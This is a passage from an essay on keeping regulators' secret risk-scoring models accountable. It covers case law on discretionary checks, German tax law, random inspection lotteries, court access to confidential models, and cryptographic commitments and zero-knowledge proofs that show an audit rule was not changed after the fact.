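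In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the US Supreme Court found it unreasonable for police to stop cars for licence checks whenever an officer chose, with no suspicion and no plan. The judges objected to the officer's unlimited discretion, but left room for checkpoints that stop all traffic. A court is likely to reject similar discretion in a regulator's checks, but a genuine lottery removes it.

German law goes further and requires automated tax risk systems to select enough cases at random for officials to examine fully. The same provision, section 88(5) of the country's tax code, forbids publishing details of these systems if that could endanger the equal and lawful collection of tax. The legislature evidently saw secrecy and random selection as ways to treat taxpayers equally.

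A regulator can most easily defend random selection as equal treatment when everyone in a comparable position has the same chance of being selected. Firms with the same score still have the same odds when each gets its own randomly drawn threshold. The regulator can justify the different results on grounds of deterrence, as long as selection leads only to an inspection. It would struggle to justify using a random draw to decide which of two firms to fine for the same offence, or to set a bank's capital requirement.

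An authority also needs a reason to give some parties higher odds of inspection than others. It may inspect restaurants twice as often as bookshops if restaurants cheat more, but it can't use a lottery to disguise odds that depend on race. Authorities should record the odds as well as the results, because a sample of 20 inspections can look biased by chance, while a table of selection probabilities shows what the authority intended.

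### Who may see the model, and when?

A court or an independent inspector can examine a model without publishing it. The EU's trade-secrets directive, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* sets out, lets judges limit access to documents and hearings and issue a public version of their ruling with the secrets removed. At least one person from each side must have access, as well as its lawyers. This works badly if a party's representative also advises hundreds of other firms. The duty of confidence outlasts the case, but the representative will still know which entry the model weighs most when advising those firms. A regulator could ask the court to appoint an expert who has no clients in the industry, though a party may reasonably object that the expert doesn't know its business.

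Delayed publication gives everyone access eventually. It suits inspection dates and randomly drawn thresholds better than weights, which tend to change slowly. A party must also learn enough to appeal in time, so a regulator that publishes after five years still needs a way to show the model to a judge sooner.

An explanation can also leave out the threshold. The authority might write, "Your vehicle costs are unusually high for a firm of your size, so please send us the invoices." The firm learns which entry caused concern and how to respond, but not how low the figure would have had to be to avoid a query. This works well for an audit but less well for a refused licence, because the applicant may need to know how far it fell short of the standard.

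### Proving that a secret rule didn't change

Under all these arrangements, people may still suspect that the agency picked a target first and adjusted the rule afterwards. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a technical answer for decisions such as audit selection. In a passage quoted by Cofone and Strandburg, it accepts that such decisions may need to stay partly opaque. The answer starts with a cryptographic commitment, which works much like a sealed envelope that anyone can inspect from outside.

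Suppose a tax authority will audit firms that score 50 or more this year.

1. Before the first return arrives, staff put the model's weights and the threshold of 50 into a file and add a long random number.
2. They run the file through a hash function, a public calculation that turns any file into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing the 50 to 49 gives a completely different one.
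3. The authority publishes the code with the date and keeps the file secret.
4. It scores the returns and selects firms for audit.
5. If a firm goes to court, the authority gives the file to the judge's expert, who runs it through the same function. If the code matches the published one, the file hasn't changed.
6. The expert then scores the firm's return with the model in the file and checks that the result is at least 50.

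The random number prevents guessing. If the file held only a whole-number threshold from 0 to 1,000, an outsider could calculate the code for every possible threshold in less than a second and see which one matched.

In principle, the authority can keep the file secret even from an expert by attaching a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The firm's software would check the proof against the published code, the firm's return and the authority's decision. The check would succeed only if applying the committed rule to that return led to that decision. Producing such proofs for a large model can take a lot of computing.

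Random draws need one more step. If an authority alone chooses the starting number for a draw that selects 2% of firms, it can try different numbers until one selects a firm it dislikes, which takes about 50 tries on average, and only then commit to that number. It should commit to a secret number before the filing deadline and, after the deadline, combine it with a number it can't control, such as the result of a public lottery. Once the audits are over, it can reveal the secret number, and anyone with the list of firms can repeat the draw.

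A commitment doesn't prove that the rule is fair, accurate or lawful, because an agency can commit to a discriminatory rule too. It also doesn't prove that the figures in the return are true or that nobody poisoned the training data. If the agency publishes ten codes for ten rules, it can later reveal whichever rule suits it, so the law should allow only one code for each period. An investigator can also bypass the rule by opening an audit on a hunch, unless the agency has to account for every audit.

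Proving that the agency applied the rule to everyone is harder still. Audited firms have a reason to check their proofs, but unaudited firms have little, and if an official quietly protects a friend's company, the company won't complain. An outside auditor would therefore have to check the whole list. Sending unaudited firms their proofs would also tell them for certain that they had scored below the threshold, so the agency should withhold those proofs until the threshold has changed.
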